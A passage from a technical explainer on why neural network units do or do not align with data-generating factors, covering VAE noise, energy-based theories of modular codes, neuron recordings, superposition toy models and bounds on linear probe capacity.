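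Suppose the two factors are size and brightness, where one unit of size changes the picture by 3 and one unit of brightness changes it by 1. The aligned code has an error of 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent variable changes the picture by √((9 + 1)/2) = √5, and the smallest error is 2 × √5 × √5 = 10. The aligned code has a lower error because the VAE can store size precisely and brightness roughly. In the rotated code, both latent variables affect the picture equally, so the VAE gains nothing by storing one more precisely than the other.

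With more latent variables, the error depends on the product of all these lengths. For a given decoder, the best rotation makes the latent variables change the picture in perpendicular directions, so that their lists of pixel changes have a dot product of zero. Rolínek and colleagues prove this for the neighbourhood of each image, using a simplified version of the VAE's loss. They assume that each latent variable either has very little noise or is pure noise that the decoder ignores. This assumption seems to hold in practice, since the simplified penalty stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for the last 97.8 per cent of training on dSprites.

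They also built a β-VAE whose encoder could produce noise tilted relative to the latent axes, which removes the supposed cause of the alignment. They compared it with other models on dSprites and two artificial datasets. One artificial dataset maps a square into three dimensions with weighted sums, and the other maps it into six dimensions with nonlinear functions. The disentanglement score is a variant of MIG. The distance to orthogonality is 0 if the latent variables change the picture in perpendicular directions, and an untrained decoder scores 1.86 on dSprites.

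| Model | Distance to orthogonality, dSprites | Disentanglement, dSprites | Disentanglement, weighted sums | Disentanglement, curved functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |
| β-VAE with tilted noise | 1.73 ± 0.14 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.31 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |

Allowing tilted noise lowered the β-VAE's score to about the level of a plain autoencoder, which is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters. But the ordinary β-VAE still scored only 0.33 on dSprites. The mechanism resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, so it favours the true factors only if they change the picture in roughly perpendicular ways and by different amounts. If one unit of size and one unit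 of brightness each changed the picture by 2, the aligned and rotated codes would both have an error of 8, and the noise would not favour either one.

### Datasets that happen to suit the VAE

The mechanism works on pixel differences, so its effect depends on how a change in a factor changes the pixels. Michlo, Klein and James (2022) argue in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* that the standard datasets suit VAEs by accident. In dSprites, the further a shape moves, the less it overlaps with its original position, so the squared pixel difference between two images tends to rise with the difference in their factor values.

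VAE training favours codes that reproduce these distances. The decoder sometimes receives a noisy sample that could equally have come from a neighbouring image, and reconstructs that image instead. This error adds little to the loss if the two images look similar, so training tends to move similar images close together in the code. In the trained β-VAEs that the researchers measured, distances in the code and in the reconstructions followed those in the pixels.

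They then built a dataset, called XYSquares, that removes the match. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. A square can take 8 horizontal and 8 vertical positions, spaced 8 pixels apart so that no two positions overlap. This gives six factors with 8 values each, or 262,144 images. To a person, the factors are as obvious as those of dSprites. But moving the red square always switches off 64 red values and switches on another 64, whether it moves by one step or seven. Shuffling its 64 positions would leave all the pixel differences unchanged, so the grid can't be recovered from these differences.

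A β-VAE and Ada-GVAE both scored very poorly on XYSquares by MIG and DCI disentanglement. Ada-GVAE trains on pairs of images that share some factors, and such pairs can in principle identify the factors. But the method has to estimate which latent variables should stay the same within each pair, which may be hard if the code has no sensible order to begin with.

Two changes restored the alignment. The first moved the grid positions closer together. With a spacing of 1 pixel, a move of one step changes 16 pixel values and a move of seven steps changes 112, so nearby positions look similar again. The second added a term to the loss that compares blurred versions of the original and the reconstruction. Blurring spreads each square over a wide area, so nearby squares overlap. Scores rose considerably for both models. Since the images and factors were the same as before, the loss function must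 have been partly responsible for the earlier failure.

Michlo and colleagues conclude that researchers have given the VAE's penalty too much credit, and that alignment comes mainly from the data and the reconstruction loss. They also note that rotating a code leaves its distances unchanged, so pixel differences cannot be the whole explanation. Both accounts are probably right, but about different steps. The pixel differences determine which images end up near each other, and the shape of the noise determines how that arrangement is oriented relative to the units.

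Even in dSprites, the noise cannot fully determine how units align with factors. Michlo and colleagues measured the average pixel difference between images that differ in one factor and found 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. These differences create a clear pressure on the VAE to separate position from size, but hardly any to align its units with the horizontal and vertical axes rather than the two diagonals. If its units track horizontal and vertical position, something else probably contributed.

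### Functions that act on one unit at a time

Most vision networks have no noise in their codes, but many apply a nonlinear function to every unit separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive activations unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so later layers cannot recover them. This makes the choice of axes matter, because rotating a code before a ReLU has a different effect from rotating it afterwards. For example, a ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same activations by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0).

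A layer like this has a *privileged basis*, meaning that the network's operations treat the units differently from other directions. This may lead features to align with single units. But the ReLU doesn't determine which features align, and each unit could still represent a mixture of features.

By contrast, the way a transformer reads from and writes to its residual stream gives a feature no reason to fall on a single coordinate. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one activation vector for each patch, and these vectors together form the residual stream. Each block of layers reads the vectors through weighted sums and adds its result back to them. If we applied the same rotation to every vector and adjusted the reading and writing weights to compensate, the network would give exactly the same outputs.

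The symmetry is not perfect in practice. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters a block, and often subtracts the average over all coordinates first, which singles out one direction. Common training algorithms such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately, so they may favour some axes even if the architecture does not. Each block also contains a hidden layer that applies a nonlinear function to every unit, which gives that layer a privileged basis. A poor unit-to-factor score for a vision transformer's residual stream therefore doesn't imply a poor score for its hidden units.

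*Network Dissection* measured how well individual units in a convolutional network match visual concepts. It examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which had been trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The researchers compared these units with 1,197 concepts, using photographs in which people had marked where most of the concepts appear. For each unit, they set a cut-off that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image locations. They then divided the overlap between the area above the cut-off and the area showing the concept by the total area the two cover. A unit counted as a detector for the concept if the result was above 0.04.

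They then applied random rotations to the 256 activations. A rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This contradicts the earlier impression of Szegedy and colleagues that random directions are as meaningful as units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports that a full rotation also greatly reduced the number of concepts detected in AlexNets trained on another collection of scenes and on ImageNet.

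The drop is too large to dismiss easily, but the test has a low bar for calling a unit a detector. If a unit's active area and a concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. A unit can also pass for several concepts, and the researchers kept only the best match. The units matched single concepts much more closely than random directions did, but many may still have responded to a mix of concepts. Some of the concepts, such as lamps and bicycle wheels, were also sparse, unlike the dense factors of a generated dataset.

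The experiment doesn't show that the ReLU was responsible either, because it included no comparable network without one. In principle, a ReLU can pass a rotated code through unchanged if the network adds a large enough constant to every unit to keep activations from ever being negative. Whether training discourages this depends on how much such constants add to the loss.

### Units that cannot go below zero and pay for activity

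Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows that these two facts together can favour units that each track one factor. Artificial networks have close equivalents. A ReLU keeps activations non-negative, and weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps the weights small. Penalties on the activations themselves are less common.

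Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, extended the theory to factors that are not independent. Write z for the factor values and u for the activations. The network must satisfy

u = W_in z + b_in, z = W_out u + b_out, u ≥ 0

so each unit is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, and weighted sums of the units recover the factors exactly. Among all such networks, the theory looks for the one with the lowest value of

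average of ‖u‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The first term is the energy spent on activity, and the second is the cost of the weights, with λ setting their balance.

If a factor's average is zero, a unit that tracks it needs an added constant just large enough to raise its lowest value to zero. The unit's energy is then its variance plus the square of that constant. A rotation changes neither the total variance nor the penalty on the weights, so only the constants determine whether an aligned code or a rotated one uses less energy.

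Suppose two factors can each be −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. In the aligned code, each unit needs an added constant of 1 to avoid negative activity and has a variance of 1, so the total energy is 4. In the rotated code, the first unit encodes (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which falls to −√2 when both factors are −1. Both units therefore need a constant of √2, which raises the total energy to 6.

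If the two factors agree nine times as often as they disagree, their correlation is 0.8. The energies are still 4 and 6, because every combination still occurs and so the lowest value of each sum stays the same. The result changes if the factors are never extreme together and the only combinations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. The correlation is then 0. The aligned code still needs constants of 1, but the rotated code now needs only 0.71, so the rotated code has the lower energy, 2 compared with 3.

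| Combinations that occur | Correlation | Energy, aligned | Energy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners, equally common | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All four corners, agreement nine times as common | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| One factor extreme, the other at zero | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The general condition has the same logic. Subtract each factor's average, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Call the two lowest values m₁ and m₂, and the covariance c. The best code gives each unit at most one factor if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

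(lowest value of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂)² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

In the third case, setting both weights to 1 gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. The condition always holds if every pair of factors reaches all four combinations of their extreme values. Dorrell and colleagues summarise this by saying that the range of the factors matters more than their statistical independence. λ doesn't appear in the condition.

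The full grids of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D contain every corner, so they suit this mechanism well. Photographs often lack corners. For example, no mouse is as large as an elephant. On this theory, the mechanism could lead a network trained on photographs to mix size with the kind of animal, even if its units would separate the two on a grid.

The theory also predicts that a network that saves energy can keep two strongly correlated factors on separate units as long as all their extreme combinations occur, whereas a VAE tends to mix correlated factors. Alignment in one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to alignment in another.

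### Testing the energy theory

In linear networks, which compute only weighted sums, the experiments closely match the mathematics. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one data point switched the best code from separate units to mixed ones, as the condition predicted. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors and found that the factors separated onto different units only when the network had all three of nonnegative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. A penalty that pushes most units toward inactivity did not have the same effect.

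The proofs don't cover nonlinear networks, but these networks show similar trends. In one experiment by Dorrell and colleagues, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it held within that region. Under the constraints, the hidden units separated the two answers when all combinations were equally common. Removing more combinations from the corners of the range made the units mix the two answers more. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, and correlations that left the full range intact had a smaller effect than removing the corners.

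The researchers found the same pattern with images from Isaac3D, using Hsu and colleagues' autoencoder with discrete units. That autoencoder has strong weight decay but allows negative activations, so this result is stronger evidence for the importance of range than for the particular account of energy.

Whittington and colleagues also tried the constraints on 3D Shapes. Adding a ReLU to the means of a β-VAE's latent variables improved its MIG. Replacing the β penalty with a strong penalty on the weights generally gave better scores than any of their β-VAEs. MIG isn't quite the right score for this theory. The theory predicts modular codes but not compact ones, because four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, use exactly as much energy as the original.

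Depth also affects whether units separate the factors. When the researchers gave a deep network the cubes of its usual inputs, units in the early layers mixed the factors, while units in the later layers separated them. They suggest that the early layers first have to undo the curved relation, and that the pressure towards separate units acts only once the activations are roughly weighted sums of the factors.

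The most serious limit is that one of Whittington and colleagues' theorems compares only codes in which each activation is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. The paper originally left out this assumption, an error that Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted after publication. A corrected version gives a counterexample with two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two units represent each of the rotated sums (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, one for its positive values and one for the size of its negative values, so all four units mix the factors. No unit needs a constant, because one unit of each pair is always at zero, and the next layer can recover the factors by subtraction. This code's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best code the theorem covers.

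No code with the same total weight penalty can have an energy below 2/3. But splitting the original factors into positive and negative halves gives an aligned code whose energy is also 2/3. When factors can be split across pairs of units like this, minimizing energy favors neither the aligned nor the rotated code in this example. A ReLU network can easily form such pairs, so how strongly the mechanism acts in ordinary vision networks is an open question, and the evidence on it comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

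The theory is also limited by its assumption that the factors are recovered perfectly. Under that assumption, a single image in a million could supply a missing corner and change the best code. Dorrell and colleagues show that a network allowed small errors will ignore combinations that are rare enough, so in practice the corners have to be reasonably common.

### Single neurons in the brain

The energy theory was partly meant to explain why some neurons in the brain respond to one thing and others to several. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, have done both. In one rodent experiment, their firing pattern shifted towards rewards, so the cells mixed location and reward. In another, they responded only to location. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the first experiment kept reward sites fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations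 of location and reward. The second included periods with randomly placed rewards, so all combinations could occur. The theory fits both results, although the researchers knew them beforehand.

They also point out that a neuron can look mixed because the experimenter has missed a variable. In a simulation with three objects whose positions were correlated, each unit tracked only one object. When they analysed the units with data on only two of the objects, the units that tracked the third seemed to respond to both of the others. Researchers who use generated images avoid this error because the program's list of factors is complete.

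In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020) examined whether neurons share axes with a VAE. They used recordings of 159 neurons from a face-responsive area of the macaque brain, made while the monkeys looked at 1,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on faces from the same collection, and some of the latent variables appeared to track features such as hair thickness or the presence of a smile.

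Their main score is a version of completeness, with neurons in place of factors. It is high if a single latent variable explains most of what the model can explain about a neuron's firing. The researchers estimated a ceiling for this score by comparing subsets of the neurons with the neurons themselves. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ significantly from this ceiling (p = 0.43). When the researchers replaced the recordings with weighted sums of the same neurons, the scores dropped significantly. As in *Network Dissection*, the original axes, here the recorded neurons, fitted better than mixtures of them.

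β-VAEs with more disentangled codes, as judged by UDR, also matched the neurons better. The β-VAE beat every alternative the researchers tried, including a plain VAE, PCA, ICA and a network trained to recognise faces. To test whether the matches were useful, they left 62 faces out of the training set and estimated the latent variables for those faces from single neurons, one neuron for each latent variable. With just twelve neurons, the decoder drew recognisable faces. The plain VAE and a plain autoencoder needed about twice as many neurons and produced worse pictures.

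These results count against the view that such neurons are meaningful only as a group, but other explanations are possible. An earlier hand-built model, which describes faces by their outline and surface appearance, had already explained the responses of single neurons well, though it scored lower than the β-VAE here. A β-VAE also tends to switch off many of its latent variables, which leaves fewer for each neuron to be spread over and could raise the score even without a close match. Photographs of faces have no list of true factors, so "hair thickness" is a person's interpretation of what a latent variable does.

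The results also don't show that the brain works like a VAE. Whittington and colleagues propose that their own theory explains the same kind of neuron, since firing rates are never negative and firing uses energy. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by showing monkeys images with known factors and varying the factors' correlations separately from their extreme combinations.

A third possibility is that the task itself determines the axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites 2024 work by Khosla and colleagues as showing that single units in brains and artificial networks can have similar tuning. It argues that a sufficiently hard task has so few good solutions that different systems arrive at the same axes. If so, there is no reason to expect those axes to match the factors a program varies to generate its images. For example, a network that learns to name objects has to recognise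 a heart at any angle, and may never need a unit that tracks the angle.

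## What superposition predicts for units and factors

A network that stores its features in superposition cannot give every feature its own unit, even under pressures that favour one feature per unit. Whether training leads to superposition depends on the data as well as the network, so the degree of superposition may differ greatly between a model trained on a small grid of factors and one trained on photographs.

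### When a network packs features together

Elhage and colleagues studied small networks whose features they defined themselves. Each input x is a list of feature values. A feature is 0 with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of units, h = Wx, and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

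With five features and two units, the result depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Similar networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had units, however rare the features were.

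The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single unit, u = f₁ − f₂. A positive activation means the first feature is active, and a negative one means the second is. This decoding fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². The expected squared error, summed over both features, is therefore 2p². A network that represents only f₁ and always outputs 0 for f₂ has an error of p.

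If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, sharing the unit gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. If each is active 90 per cent of the time, sharing gives 1.62 and dropping gives 0.9. The two errors are equal at p = 1/2, or at p = 1/3 if the network outputs the average value of the dropped feature instead of 0.

Superposition is useful when there are more features than units and each feature is rarely active. It also needs a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, to remove interference between features. A feature's importance matters too, because a network may drop a feature that does little to reduce the loss, or give an especially useful one its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that the switch between these outcomes is abrupt in their small networks, but they caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

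### Three features in two units

The case of three colours in a plane, mentioned at the start, shows both how superposition works and how it fails. The three directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and applies the ReLU.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Activations u₁, u₂ | Readings of the three features | After the ReLU |
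|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are equally active, it recovers only those two, at half strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an image with none of them, so no decoder, however complex, can distinguish the two images.

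This problem seldom arises when features are rare. If each of three features is active in 5 per cent of images, independently of the others, then 95 per cent of the images with any active feature have only one. All three are active in about one image in 8,000.

Dense factors constantly have this problem. Adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activations unchanged, so the code loses whatever the three factors have in common. If the factors are independent and have equal variance, even the best weighted sums of the activations lose a third of each factor's variance. The total loss is the same as giving two factors a unit each and dropping the third, so overlap doesn't reduce it. Shi and colleagues give the general rule that, for d such factors, weighted sums of m units lose at least d − m factors' worth of variance.

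Both units are mixed in this code, since u₁ = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2 and u₂ = 0.87(f₂ − f₃).

### Why dense factors need not overlap

The standard factor datasets meet neither condition for superposition. They have only five to seven varying factors, which is fewer than the number of latent variables in a typical VAE or units in a layer of an ordinary vision network. The factors are also dense.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) makes the second condition more precise by measuring each feature's capacity, which is how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others and 2/3 for each feature in the 120-degree arrangement. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the number of units. The paper finds the best way to divide capacity among independent features under a simplified, quadratic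 loss.

According to Shi and colleagues, whether a feature can share dimensions with others depends on its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its distance from the mean, divided by its squared variance. Rare, large departures from the mean make the kurtosis high, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Features of moderate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, while a feature with kurtosis below 3 gets either a whole dimension or none.

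The factors of a full grid have a kurtosis well below the threshold of 3. An evenly spread factor has a kurtosis of 1 if it takes two values, 1.5 if it takes three, and 1.8 if it takes 32. A yes-or-no feature that is absent from most images has a kurtosis above 3 only if it appears in fewer than about 21 per cent of them.

The argument so far consists of simple arithmetic and published results about toy models. These suggest but don't show that a VAE or a classifier trained only on dSprites has little reason to store the factors in superposition. The inference seems reasonable, but it has three weak points.

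One caveat is that the network may not treat each factor as a single feature. It could store "red object" and "green object" as separate features, each of which would be present in a tenth of the images in 3D Shapes and have a kurtosis of 8.1. Counting every value of every factor separately gives 57 features for 3D Shapes, 100 for MPI3D and 113 for dSprites. These would fit without overlapping in a layer of 512 units, but not in a code with ten latent variables. The values of one factor also never occur together, so they can share dimensions with little interference. The argument is therefore most reliable for wide layers, and for factors such as size that a network can easily represent as a single quantity.

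A code with too few units can also mix dense factors. Shi and colleagues cite Tom McGrath's calculation for two important features and one unit, with no constant in the decoder. When the features are active often enough, the best solution gives both about the same positive weight, so the unit stores roughly their sum. A VAE with three latent variables trained on the five factors of dSprites might have mixed units for a similar reason.

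A factor can have a dimension to itself without having its own unit. Even if a model trained on dSprites has no superposition, its units will line up with the factors only if something else, such as the noise in a VAE, favours that alignment.

### What a network trained on photographs brings to dSprites

Photographs contain far more to represent than images generated from known factors. Elhage and colleagues point out that a dog-breed classifier could use a floppy-ear detector, and that most positions in an image contain no dog's head, curve or horizontal edge. A network trained on photographs could therefore use very many features, most of them rare. These are the conditions that led to superposition in the toy models. However, nobody knows how many features such a network stores. Shi and colleagues note that a trained network's features are usually unknown and have to be estimated.

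If features share units in such a network, they still share them when a researcher shows the network white hearts on a black background. This is also an inference, but it follows because testing a network does not change its weights.

The three-feature code shows what could happen. Suppose that training on photographs produced the three directions above, and that dSprites activates only two of the features, one in proportion to the shape's size and the other in proportion to its horizontal position. The third might be a texture that dSprites never contains. On these images, the code reduces to

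u₁ = size − position/2, u₂ = 0.87 × position

There are now two factors and two units, so the layer appears to have enough units to give each factor its own. But the first unit mixes the two factors, because the layer also represents another feature that never appears in the test images. If size and position have equal variance, 80 per cent of the first unit's variance comes from size and 20 per cent from position. A linear probe still recovers both factors perfectly, because position is u₂/0.87 and size is u₁ + 0.58u₂.

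In a real network, the relation between factors and features is probably less simple. Many rare features, such as an edge at the far left or a curve near the centre, might together represent the shape's horizontal position. As the shape moves across the image, it would activate these features one after another, and each would share units with features unrelated to position.

One could test the inference by training two copies of a network with the same objective, one on dSprites and one on photographs, and measuring the angles between the directions in which different factors move their activations. If the inference is right, these directions should overlap more in the network trained on photographs. The objective matters because a classifier trained to name objects may discard the shape's position, whatever images it learns from.

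### Four causes of a mixed unit

A mixed unit is weak evidence of superposition, because at least three other things can cause one. The simplest is rotation, as in the rotated toy code, where the feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the units. Shi and colleagues do not count such codes as superposition, because their definition requires the feature directions to overlap.

A factor can also spread over several units because a single line represents it poorly. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities follow curves in activation space and some concepts take up several dimensions. For the angle θ of a heart, a vision network might use two units whose activations trace a circle, but neither unit has to peak when the heart is upright. A unit that peaks at 45 degrees equals (cos θ + sin θ)/√2. This unit will appear to mix two factors evenly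 if a researcher scores the sine and cosine separately, but to encode only one if the researcher scores the angle as a single factor.

Factors that are not circular can also be spread across several units. For example, eight units might each be active for four neighbouring values of the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites. Each unit responds only to horizontal position but has just 0.54 of the 5 bits of information about it. MIG is 0 because all eight units have the same amount of information.

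The remaining cause of mixed units is chance at initialisation. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show with theory and experiments that mixed units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. The random starting weights happen to link several features to the same unit, and training then strengthens the overlap. Regularisation and noise in the activations can both have this effect. Shi and colleagues say the mechanism has been established in stylised settings, but add that the study also observed it in trained models.

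A rough estimate of how often features share a unit assumes that each feature starts out linked to one unit at random. The chance that at least two of five factors share a unit is then 2 per cent in a layer of 512 units and 70 per cent in a code of ten. With 500 features in 512 units, about 62 per cent of the features share a unit with at least one other. Whether they still share it after training probably depends on how often they occur together. Two rare features that never occur together can share a unit with little harm, whereas two factors of a full grid both affect every image, so there is strong pressure during training to separate them.

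Different observations would point to each cause:

| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Factors move the activations in perpendicular directions, and one fixed rotation gives each factor its own unit |
| Superposition | A decoder recovers more features than the layer has units, with larger errors when more features are active at once |
| Circular or continuous factor | When only that factor changes, the activations trace a loop or a curve, and the unit ignores all other factors |
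| Chance at initialisation | Features share a unit while other units stand idle, and the starting weights already linked them to it |

Retraining from another seed does not distinguish superposition from chance, because in both cases the seed can change which features share a unit. Adding units is more informative, because superposition should disappear once there are enough units for every useful feature, while chance overlaps should only become rarer. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* notes that the two causes can also occur together.

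The weights of a linear probe do not show how a network stores a factor, so the angles between probes can differ from the angles between the factors themselves. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to its activations when the feature is present, from the probe vector that reads the feature out. They prove that the two can be almost perpendicular. In the example with size and position, the representation vectors are 120 degrees apart, but the probe vectors are 60 degrees apart. With a generated dataset, a researcher can measure the representation vectors directly by changing one factor by a step, holding the others fixed, and averaging the change in the activations over many images.

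Five factors cannot prove superposition in a layer of 512 units, even if the angles between their directions match what superposition predicts. The strongest evidence would be recovering more features than the layer has units, but no standard factor dataset has enough factors for that. Factor directions that are far from perpendicular do rule out a pure rotation, and they are expected if the network also stores many features absent from the dataset.

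### Linear storage does not imply linear readout

Earlier, we said a factor has its own direction if some weighted sum of the activations recovers it without interference. Superposition requires separating two claims which that definition combines. *Linear representation* means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. *Linear accessibility*, which linear representation does not guarantee, means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each value, up to a small error.

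The code with two features in one unit, u = f₁ − f₂, stores both features linearly. But according to Shi and colleagues, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 99 per cent if each feature is active in one image in a hundred (p = 0.01). A linear probe can therefore score low on a feature that the network has stored, because the probe is too simple.

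Garg and colleagues work out how many units each kind of readout needs. Suppose that a layer has d units and stores N features, of which at most k are active at once. If the decoder may be nonlinear, results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that it is enough for d to be of the order of

k log(N/k)

The decoder searches for feature values that would produce exactly these activations, and chooses the list with the smallest total size. It has to solve this problem again for every image, and no fixed weighted sum can do the same.

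For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that it is enough for d to be of the order of k² log N, and that d must be at least of the order of

(k²/log k) × log(N/k)

The width a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so even with linear probes a layer can store exponentially many features as it gets wider. But the width needed grows almost with the square of k, the number of features active at once.

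The square comes from the way errors add up in a probe for one feature. Every other active feature adds an error equal to its value multiplied by its overlap with the probe, and in the worst case these errors all have the same sign. To keep the total error below ε with k features active, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so the number of units d must be proportional to k²/ε². The additional factor of log N keeps even the largest overlap among all pairs small enough.

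This shows that k² log N units are enough, but a cleverer arrangement might need fewer. To rule that out, Garg and colleagues consider a table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature direction, where each entry is the overlap between the two. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the probes to work. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed d, but a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes.

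A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe interferes with at least 2k features. At least k of these interferences have the same sign. An input that activates those k features together pushes the probe's error above ε, which contradicts the assumption that the probes work.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one million features, of which 100 are active at once. It estimates that recovering them would take about 920 units with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical transformer has 4,096 coordinates in each activation vector, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

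These figures show how the formulas scale and are not exact requirements. They match the two formulas with natural logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1, since 100 × ln(10,000) is 921 and (10,000/ln 100) × ln(10,000) is 20,000. The lower bound also does not apply to this example, because it requires a permitted error greater than √5 × k^1.5/√N. That threshold is 22.4 here, and a feature that varies between −1 and 1 has a range of only 2. With one million features and a permitted error of 0.5, the theorem covers at most 36 active features.

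The bounds also concern the worst case, since the probes must work for every allowed combination of active features. A probe can do much better on average if the worst combinations are rare. This explains why a ReLU helps so much when two rare features share one unit, even though Garg and colleagues prove that adding a ReLU and a constant to each probe does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can support. The decoder in that example fails when both features are active, which barely affects its average score but would violate a guarantee that covers every combination.

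The limit matters less for linear probes on a full grid. The dataset contains only a few factors, and a probe fitted to its images needs to cancel only the interference that occurs in them, as in the example with size and position. The limit matters more for photographs, where many rare features may be active together.

Superposition can also make a linear classifier fail on new combinations of features even when it is perfect on the combinations used to fit it, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out. In the three-feature code, a cut-off at 0.25 on the first reading detects the first feature without error as long as only one feature is active at a time. When all three are fully active, the reading is 0 and the classifier misses the first feature. A probe could therefore fail on held-out combinations of factors even though the network stores every feature linearly.

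### Networks that hold the same features can look different

If two networks store the same features but pack them into their units differently, comparing them unit by unit will make them seem less alike than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the size of this effect for scores that match units between networks in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If every unit in the first network tracks one feature and every unit in the second is an equal mixture of n independent features, the best possible correlation between a matched pair is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features.

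The researchers tested this on toy networks that compressed 64 features, each active 10 per cent of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained two networks of each size from different random seeds. Networks of the same size arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network whose mixture of features correlated with its own at 0.5 or above. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network and matched the SAE latents instead of the units. The similarity rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8. The researchers suspect it fell because the two 8-unit networks had stored few of the same features.

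Longon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with pairs of image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Using SAE latents raised the similarity in both layers they tested in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and in a late layer of the convolutional network ResNet50. It lowered the similarity in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. One explanation they give is that features at that depth are simpler and less tangled, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits.

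They also used the networks to predict how the human visual cortex responds to photographs. In the participant whose results they report in full, replacing the units with SAE latents improved the predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. The other three participants showed similar patterns. But the true features of these networks and of the brain are unknown, so the researchers cannot rule out that the SAEs created useful new features instead of separating existing ones.

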